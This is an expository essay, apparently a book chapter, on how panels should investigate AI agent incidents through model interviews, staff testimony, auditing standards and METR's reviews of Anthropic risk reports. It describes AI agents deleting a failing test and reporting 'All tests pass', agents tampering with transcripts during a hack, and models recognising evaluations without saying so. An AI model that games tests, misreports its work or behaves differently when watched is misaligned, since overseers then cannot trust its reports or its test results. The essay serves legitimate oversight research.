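It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people easily fail. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether an AI model could predict a person's decisions after reading an interview with them. They did not ask people to predict their own decisions. An AI interviewer spent about an hour with each of 46 adults, asking ten open questions and a few follow-ups. The adults then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer.

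GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview and 0.392 with no information about the person, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants scored 0.407. The interviews helped GPT-5 identify participants' personality types, but for 85 per cent of its errors on the multiple-choice questions, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

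The comparison with AI systems is limited because the participants only said what they would do and were not observed doing it. Still, it shows that a long and revealing interview may contain almost nothing about the decision in question. A panel that interviews a model about its values for an hour may learn how the model describes them but still be unable to predict how it will handle a failing test at the end of a long task. Knowing what others do was at least as useful as the individual's own account, as it was with Blandfort and Pawar's models.

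### Evaluation awareness

Tests of behaviour have a weakness too. In scenarios that tempted models to commit blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in 480 runs at each reasoning setting. The models may behave well, or they may have recognised the scenarios, which Anthropic published in 2025. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

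Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Frontier models answer correctly well above chance, which shows that they can tell the difference, but not that they were thinking about it at the time. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers usually report a measure from an AI judge that searches the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal states, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes.

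These measures can give different results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on the measure of written remarks about being tested, but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's internal states suggested that it considered it might be in a test.

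The problem persists in more recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more remarks about being tested than earlier models did. It also reports that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was "not always verbalized". A low count of such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model believed a test was real work.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results. One group inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on their answers. Another found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. A third trained models on documents describing how safety tests work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. The effect probably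 depends on the model and the behaviour, so a panel should not assume it is either zero or large.

As with the traced messages, 300 tests without misconduct normally put the rate of misconduct below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model recognises 29 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 213 tests are informative and the limit rises to 1.4 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, only 30 are informative and the limit is about 10 per cent.

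The real loss may be greater, because a model recognises some kinds of test more readily than others. In Mythos Preview, the clearest written signs of recognising a test appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one that told the model a hostile AI had stolen it, and in those designed to hint at a test. So the tests of the most dangerous conduct may be the least informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to consider the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, and says this absence does not establish reliability across settings.

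A model's awareness of being examined is a bigger problem for interviews than for tests. A panel can make a test resemble ordinary work, for instance by restarting the agent from a real transcript. But a question about whether a model would misbehave is obviously part of an examination, whoever asks it. The answer is at best evidence of what the model says when examined, but the panel wants to know what it does the rest of the time.

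### Choosing what to test

A model's predictions can still save a panel some work. Suppose the panel on the deleted test has 500 possible projects and can test the agent on only 50. It should first look at measurements of similar models, which were the best guide in Blandfort and Pawar's results. It can then show the model pairs of projects and ask in which one an AI agent would be more likely to delete a test. This wording combines two approaches that worked better than asking a model for its own rate, although nobody has shown that they work better together.

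The panel might use these sources to choose 35 of the projects and draw the other 15 at random from the rest, because the model's predictions may all be wrong in the same direction. If the agent deletes tests as often in the random projects as in the chosen ones, the predictions were useless, and the panel should stop relying on them.

The panel also needs to check that its new scenarios recreate the pressure that led to the misconduct. When Blandfort and Pawar had an AI model write new scenarios from a description of each behaviour, the tested models' conduct in them correlated at only +0.14 with their conduct in the original ones. The correlation was much higher, at +0.56, for scenarios about blackmail and similar acts, but it dropped to +0.27 when the writing model also saw the original text of those scenarios. The writing model had copied their format, a session with an email inbox, but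 seldom the conflict that provoked the harmful choice. The panel can guard against this by first rebuilding the incident in the same way as its new scenarios. If the agent rarely deletes the test in the rebuilt version, although it often did so in reruns from the original transcript, then good behaviour in the new scenarios is weak evidence of how it would act under the original pressure.

A prediction of misconduct is a reason to run a test early, but the panel should never skip a test because good conduct was predicted. If the panel publishes a prediction, it should print the measured rate beside it or state that nobody has measured it.

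## Interviewing staff and reviewing the developer's own report

Staff can fill some of the gaps that the system and its transcripts leave. The version history of the invoicing project shows when the agent deleted the rounding test, but not whether the team had seen an earlier agent delete a test and decided to do nothing about it. A willing engineer could easily tell the panel whether that had happened.

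### What staff know

| Subject | What staff can add | Records that could support it | How a witness's position may colour the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company selected the data | The search terms, who chose them, which systems nobody searched | The same search, run again while the panel watches | Whoever made the selection may defend it as complete |
| What the team tried | Abandoned fixes, experiments nobody wrote up | Experiment logs, rejected code changes | People remember best the attempts that fit their present explanation |
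| What people knew, and when | Who saw a warning and how they understood it | Dated messages, alerts, meeting notes | Someone who ignored a clear warning may recall it as ambiguous |

Anthropic's search for incidents among its own transcripts illustrates the first row. Anthropic later explained that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent do the first scan, which missed the fourth incident. A later, much larger search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A panel that received only the results of the first scan would have had little reason to doubt them. Asking how the search worked would at least have shown the panel where it might fail.

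Employees also have their own interests. Many people at AI companies hold shares, and Anthropic was planning to go public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It isn't obvious which answers these interests would encourage. A claim that AI is speeding up the company's research might please investors, but it would be awkward for a company whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. A panel should therefore record each witness's role and look for witnesses with different interests, such as people on other teams or former employees.

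### The auditing rule on inquiry

Financial auditors also depend on what employees tell them, and their standards limit how far they may rely on it. Under the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500 (the version effective from 2009), inquiry, or asking people questions, can produce important evidence, including evidence of a misstatement. But "inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient audit evidence" that there is no material misstatement, or that a control (a procedure for preventing or catching errors) works.

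The American standard, AS 1105, comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It omits the word "ordinarily": "Inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level, or to support a conclusion about a control.

A panel should follow the international wording in treating good and bad news differently. An employee's report that something went wrong may be a finding, but the panel should check a report that nothing went wrong.

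Suppose a warehouse manager tells an auditor that staff count the stock every month. The auditor asks for the dated count sheets, watches a count, and recounts some of the shelves. If an outside firm stores part of the stock, the auditor writes to that firm directly. Both standards generally treat evidence from independent sources as more reliable than the company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained second hand. ISA 500 also treats a written record made at the time as more reliable than a later spoken account.

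The same steps work for software. If a manager at the invoicing company says a safeguard stops agents from deleting tests, the panel should read the safeguard's settings and then try to delete a test from an agent's account. If a panel can't corroborate a statement, it can still publish it as an unverified statement. OpenAI's reason for starting the review period on 26 June is one example, because Wijk and colleagues had no authority to check it.

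### Twelve times and 1.9 times

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, compares staff testimony with measurements of a related subject. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research rather than investigating an incident, but it raises the same problem of how to interpret interviews. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute (the processing power used for training), staffing data and employee surveys. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

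In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as an average, while Infobae reports it as the upper end. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported a gain about half as large.

The benchmarks gave a much smaller number. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

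These figures measure different things. The figure of 12 compares an employee's output today with what the same person would produce without AI. The figure of 1.9 compares how fast the models are improving now with how fast they improved before October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

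Both figures could even be right, as an illustration with an invented division of work shows. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes 52 of those hours 12 times as fast. The 52 hours shrink to 4.3. The other 48, perhaps spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next, take as long as before. The project now takes 52.3 hours, so the overall gain is 100 / 52.3, or 1.9. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall gain is

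1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*).

If AI had sped up the work in those 52 hours only sixfold, the overall gain would still have been about 1.8. Staff could therefore truthfully report that their own gain had doubled while the project hardly sped up. Even if the work in those 52 hours took no time at all, the overall gain would be only 2.1. With a 12-fold gain on 36 per cent of the work, the overall gain would be 1.5, the low end of the benchmark interval; with the same gain on 70 per cent, it would be 2.8, the high end.

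The calculation behind the 52 per cent assumes that 12 is accurate for part of the work, that AI leaves the rest unchanged, and that models improve in step with the hours saved, so the result is not an estimate of anything at Anthropic. It's at least as likely that the employees overestimated their gains, or that much of their extra output does little to improve the next model.

The benchmark figure is better evidence than the polls, but it is also rough. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure is higher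 because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. METR also warned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, tentatively estimating about 80 per cent. Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

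The interviews were probably more useful for learning how people worked. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions. A researcher can know this from an ordinary working week, and a panel could check it against records of who started and finished each task, but no employee can observe how fast the whole company is moving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, broadly accepted METR's conclusions. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, even he wrote that AI was speeding up the research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

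### Why estimates of one's own productivity go wrong

METR already had reason to distrust such estimates. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

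This result is now out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, developers had become reluctant to work without them. One admitted leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the experiment will underestimate the gain. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion from February 2026 that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that METR's data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

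A panel therefore can't infer from the 2025 trial whether Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains today, or by how much. But the trial shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool helps at all, even just after using it, so a panel should not treat an employee's confidence as support for the reported figure.

Better questions can make staff estimates more reliable. METR (2026) surveyed people about how they divided their working time among activities and how much they used AI for each. With similar answers, a panel could replace the invented 52 per cent with an estimate and check it against task records. The survey also asked what people spent on AI tools and how much money they would accept to go without them. Someone who claims a 12-fold gain but would give up the tools for a small payment probably hasn't thought hard about the claimed gain.

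### Whether staff are free to speak

Good questions make little difference if employees believe they could lose their jobs for answering. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

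Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

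OpenAI disputes this, saying that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also told the *Wall Street Journal* the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The public statements don't show who is right.

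The dismissals could make witnesses more cautious whether or not the three broke the rules. If OpenAI was punishing contact with METR, its staff have good reason to say less to the next panel. Even if the three did break the rules, their former colleagues may not know which conversations were the problem. The researchers warned of a chilling effect. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

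A general assurance that staff may cooperate is too vague. Before the first interview, a panel should ask the developer for written permission that names the subjects each witness may discuss, and for a contact who can decide the same day whether a witness may give an answer they are unsure about. It should offer interviews without a manager in the room. It can also ask the developer to notify it before disciplining anyone over contact with the panel, and contact the witnesses again some months later. These steps don't protect an employee completely, but the written permission would leave a record to consult in any later dispute about what the employee was allowed to say.

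### Reviewing a written risk report

Like an interview, a developer's risk report is a statement by an interested party, though it is more carefully argued. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) into eight main claims. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which a panel should treat like any other self-report.

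METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out a method for checking a developer's own report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's method amounts to five steps.

1. Find the claims on which the conclusion depends. Anthropic relied on three general ones: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.
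2. Ask of each claim whether the report gives enough information, whether the reasoning holds, and whether the reviewer agrees. The answers can differ, because a reviewer may accept a badly argued claim on other evidence.
3. Grade each problem by whether it could change the main conclusion.
4. Ask the developer to confirm in writing the assumptions that the argument needs. METR calls its list of these an assurance checklist.
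5. Follow up on the answers, and record what changed.

Reviewers can find some weaknesses in a report from its text alone. Anthropic had cited how easily certain prompts got around Opus 4's safeguards as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR objected that this was barely any evidence about the model's reliability. Other questions depended on facts missing from the report. For example, Anthropic argued that its training would have made it hard for the model to hide its abilities, but it did not describe that training in enough detail for METR to judge the claim.

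The checklist is still a form of inquiry. METR had used one with OpenAI in 2025, and reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its test results for GPT-5. Auditors collect similar written statements from managers, but under the international standard on these, ISA 580, they are not sufficient on their own. Written answers are harder for the developer to reinterpret later than spoken ones. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders can't compare them with anything that comes to light afterwards.

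METR asked follow-up questions about how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Other panels should ask about whistleblowing too, but they need to ask employees as well as the company.

METR has applied much of this approach to later reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in two versions, from February and March. The two reviews from the autumn of 2026 cover separate sections of the August report.

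| Review | What METR read | Interviews and other evidence | What changed during the review | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | The report with and without redactions, and an internal critique by Anthropic staff | Interviews with key employees, written answers, sample test data | Significant problems fell from six to three, minor ones from 17 to nine | Opus 4 might reason towards harmful ends without writing it down |
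| METR, March 2026 | The unredacted report, in two versions | METR's own tests of the model, other non-public material | Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again | Opus 4.6 may have recognised the alignment tests, so they could have missed misconduct |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | None | METR made minor changes to its review and none to its conclusions | The methodology, though not the finding of low risk |
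| METR, 5 November 2026 | The public and private reports | The internal data and staff interviews from the 11-week assessment | METR's view of possible bottlenecks to further progress shifted several times | The public report understated the acceleration |

(For the disagreement in the third row, the source is a summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.)

The falling number of problems in the first row is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic repaired some of its arguments and answered other objections in conversation, so a reader of the final documents can't always see why METR dropped a point. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published reviews of both versions and recommended its review of the report as first received. If a panel publishes only its review of the corrected report, the developer's original reasoning will look stronger than it was.

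In the same review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside the report, so a reviewer who considered only the text could not have used it.

### What internal data add

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research, one in May 2026 and one in November 2026. Comparing them gives the clearest evidence of what internal data add to a review.

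In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The report cited a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to surveys like this. The report also relied on internal tests and monitoring but only summarised the results, though METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other projects. METR's main criticism was that the argument was weak, not that the conclusion was false.

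By November, METR had the figures. Anthropic had written in its August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of the work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which it could hardly have established from the public text. The two reviews covered different editions of the report and different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the change from questioning an argument to disputing a fact is what one would expect from better access.

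Even with better access, reviewers still had to use judgment. With the figures in hand, METR called it only "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal post, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Readers should distinguish a reviewer's personal view from the panel's finding.

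Reading a developer's report carefully and interviewing honest staff cannot reveal a failure that the developer has not noticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off in 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The company published its February risk report during that time without knowing about the gap. An employee who told a reviewer then that the filters were working would have been honest but mistaken. A reviewer who sent a prohibited request through a contractor's account would probably have found the problem the same day.

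## Writing and publishing the report

Most people will know a review only through its published report. They can't question the witnesses or read the transcripts, so the panel has to publish enough for them to decide how much to trust each finding.

### What readers need

A report should start with the questions the panel agreed to answer and those the developer refused. The Hugging Face panel printed both.

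The report should make clear what kind of evidence each passage relies on. Wijk and colleagues print verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought in quotation marks and paraphrases in curly braces, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They also warn that some results come from experiments they ran on an earlier, smaller set of transcripts and could not repeat on the full set.

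Labels like these help readers count the independent sources. In the invoicing case, the transcript and the version history are two independent sources of evidence for the deletion. A resumed copy's account and an AI reader's summary both come from the transcript, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

Each finding needs a level of confidence and the numbers behind it. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. From these counts, a reader can work out that the true share is probably between 15 and 49 per cent, which would be impossible if the report said only "about a third of agents". They also report that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that looser definitions had given about 50 per cent. A panel that printed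 only one of these figures could mislead readers about how common the problem is, because the estimate depends heavily on the definition.

For each main finding, the panel should also describe a result that would change its mind. For instance, the Hugging Face panel would have strong reason to doubt its view of the motive if the main model attacked just as often when it knew that the scorer checked only the secret string. This description takes only a sentence, and it gives a later panel an experiment to request.

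Reviewers who disagree should say so in the report. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, acknowledges that the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, although most of those who worked on it accepted the main estimate. A panel should also state how many members dissented, in which direction, and whether they dispute a fact or only its weight. Two reviewers of the deleted test might agree on every log entry and still disagree about whether "All tests pass" was deceptive. If the report explained this, readers would know that more logs are unlikely to settle the matter.

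The report should include the developer's reply, in the developer's own words, beside the findings. OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face panel's draft, and the panel made corrections and also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Corrections are welcome, but changes of emphasis need more care. If a panel moves the sentence "The agent did not tell the engineer" from the first page to an appendix, the report still contains every fact, but most readers will miss the most important one. The panel can guard against this by publishing the report from before and after the developer's comments, or a list of the changes the developer asked for. METR published the original and the updated text of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research.

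OpenAI published a separate report on the incident. The panel did not see it before publication and had no authority to check its claims. OpenAI drew on the panel's work when writing it, so agreement between the two reports may not be independent confirmation.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose the panel on the deleted test has the version history, the build server's logs, the interviews with 90 copies and the 200 reruns. It could write:

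> The agent knowingly deleted an important test to deceive the engineer. It admitted this in 90 per cent of interviews. It will do the same whenever it cannot complete a task.

Or it could write:

> After two failed repairs, the agent deleted the rounding test, then told the engineer "All tests pass" without mentioning the deletion. The panel has very high confidence in this finding, based on the version history, the build server's log and the message. It also has very high confidence that the accounts department still relied on the test, based on the department's own statement. The model deleted the test in 60 of 100 reruns with an irrelevant note, and in 35 of 100 with a note that the accounts department relied on it. The model is therefore less likely to delete a test when it reads that people need it. The panel has high confidence in this finding for this project, but low confidence that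 such a note would have prevented the original deletion. It would withdraw the finding if reruns from other points in the transcript showed no difference. The panel did not establish whether the agent meant to mislead the engineer, or measure how often the model deletes tests in other projects.

The first version begins with a fact and adds two claims about the agent's mind. "Knowingly" and "important" imply that the agent understood what the test was for, but in its chain of thought the agent called the test outdated. No record shows that the agent intended "to deceive". The 90 per cent figure comes from the leading question alone. When the panel asked an open question, only 7 per cent of copies mentioned the deletion. The copies counted in the 90 per cent admitted to a deletion, but the first version presents this as an admission of deceit. The last sentence makes a prediction about every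 task from one event.

The second version could also go wrong if the panel hedged every finding equally. "The agent may have removed a test" would be too weak, because the version history proves that it did. If every sentence has "may" in it, readers can't tell which findings are doubtful.

The accurate version is several times as long, and journalists will shorten it, so the panel should write the short version itself, for example: "The agent deleted a test that was still in use and did not tell the engineer." This is almost as blunt as the overstated finding, and the records fully support it.

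### Standards for reporting

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of background information to accompany any evaluation of an AI system. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six features of the evaluation, and for each one the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

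Staufer and colleagues checked what evaluators already disclosed by scoring 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. A report got 2 for full information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The last column of the table applies the same headings to the Hugging Face report.

| Feature | What to disclose | Average score, out of 2 | In the Hugging Face report |
|---|---|---|---|
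| Auditor identity | Expertise, background | 0.75 | The three reviewers' names and employers |
| Scope | What the evaluators examined and why, and when the result goes out of date | 1.25 | Seven questions, the dates, the excluded topics |
| Methodology | Procedures, and how to interpret the results | 1.15 | The datasets, the AI searches and their known errors |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, time, computing, money | 0.35 | Six days, about $400,000 in credits, no use of the main model |
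| Process integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | No fee, free credits, the effect of company relationships on the drafting |
| Review mechanisms | Outside checks, ways to submit corrections | 1.10 | OpenAI's feedback and the kinds of change that followed |

The reports were weakest on the information a sceptical reader would look for first. Seven of the 20 specified the evaluators' access and resources. Only three gave any details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model. None stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further training of the model.

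Many of the 20 were developers' own papers, with no outside evaluator to select. But seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes, and all seven scored zero on process integrity. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for review mechanisms.

Existing rules gave evaluators little reason to do better. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two called for disclosure about access and resources. The experts they interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and tend to read evaluation reports only for the main points. This is another reason for a panel to write its own short summary.

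Audit cards are a proposal, and filling one in takes time that a small panel may not have. METR made its own proposals on 14 October 2026. Reuters reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

A redaction statement tells readers whether a developer removed any information that is important to the conclusions and not described in the text. METR has already put one at the top of its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report on four developers, and at the top of its August and November reports. Readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement of what was important, but without the statement they could not tell a complete report from one with its main evidence missing.

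### Whether well-cited reports are well supported

A report can meet every disclosure standard and still cite evidence that is irrelevant to its findings. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how easily this happens when an AI model writes the report. The reports concerned the meaning of policy texts, so the study is only indirectly about conduct reviews, but it separates the amount of evidence a report cites from the relevance of that evidence, which readers often confuse.

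Yoo had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from laws and other documents on AI governance. The model had to identify the issues in each passage and cite evidence for what it wrote. It wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions, 600 in total. The conditions differed only in the supply of evidence.

In some conditions the evidence consisted of extracts from the passage, with notes on the issues it raised. In others it came from inside a second small model, Gemma 2 2B. Yoo used several tools meant to describe what a model is computing. One, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, which then receive short readable labels. Another, the logit lens, shows which words look most likely partway through the model's computation.

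Five reviewers checked the results. They wrote reference answers from the passages before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for three of those conditions. Misuse means reading too much into internal evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant items, so a lower misuse score is better.

| Evidence supplied | Items per report | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
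|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 19.70 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 22.97 | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal evidence alone, the model cited 10.13 items per report, compared with 3.87 when it had extracts and notes. The reports based on internal evidence alone looked better supported, but they were less firmly tied to the passage and less useful. Reports were most useful when the model had both kinds of evidence, though this may be partly because it had more material. The misuse scores exaggerate the difference, because a model with no internal evidence has little chance to misuse it.

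In the fourth condition, Yoo gave the model internal evidence in the usual format but took it from a different passage, without telling the model. The model cited almost as many items as before, 9.65 per report. It used 96 per cent of the available sparse autoencoder entries, compared with 93 per cent when they came from the right passage. So the model seems to have cited these entries because they were easy to read, whether or not they were relevant.

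The reviewers gave 39 of these 60 reports at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. The reports were mostly right about the passage, which the model could read for itself, but cited evidence that belonged to a different passage. Only three of the 39 contained any warning that the evidence was weak.

The number of citations therefore doesn't show whether a report is well supported, and checking that its conclusion is plausible won't expose the problem. A conduct review may be more vulnerable than Yoo's reports were, because an AI reader that misunderstands a policy passage can look at it again, but no single document states why an agent acted as it did. Yoo tested only one small model as the writer, and larger models may be better at rejecting irrelevant evidence. Still, few people could check every reference by hand in an AI analysis as long as the Hugging Face panel's.

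A panel can have someone who did not write the findings check 60 citations chosen at random and decide whether each cited record supports its sentence. If all 60 do, the share of bad citations is probably below 5 per cent. The panel can also borrow Yoo's method by secretly swapping ten citations between findings before the check. If the checker accepts several of the swapped citations, the panel should not rely on the checker's approval of the rest.

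### What developers removed

The August report on Hugging Face and the November assessment of Anthropic had similar terms but very different results. In both cases the developer could remove any non-public information, except that OpenAI could not remove a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers could disclose whether the developer had removed important material.

OpenAI mainly removed detail. The panel's private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the panel paraphrased some of the others. It paraphrased one agent's discovery that it was not alone as {The fetched paths of other users are in the cache. This is important.} A paraphrase like this is enough to show what the agent noticed, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent intended,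 because readers can't tell whether "important" was the agent's own word. A panel with a limited number of quotations should therefore use them for disputed points, such as whether the agents knew that the attack was forbidden.

Anthropic removed much more. According to uncutnews.ch's translation, METR could freely publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers learn that METR found none likely to stop further progress but cannot see how it reached that view. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

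In his post on the assessment, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was concerned about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

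The second reason is serious. If AI development is already accelerating dangerously, publishing the most effective methods could well speed it up further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider who can't see the material can't tell which passages the safety argument applies to.

The redactions also do more harm because the evidence is unclear. According to the translation, much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another careful reader might have reached a different estimate, but outsiders can't see the evidence to make one. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

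METR had judged an earlier set of redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Materiality is the difficult criterion in the November case because the removed evidence clearly mattered to the conclusions. Anthropic could address this by letting a second outside group read everything under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agrees with the estimate and how confident it is. This would give competitors nothing they could use. Anthropic could also commit to releasing the redacted passages after a fixed period, once the methods are no longer new.

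### The negotiations over editorial control

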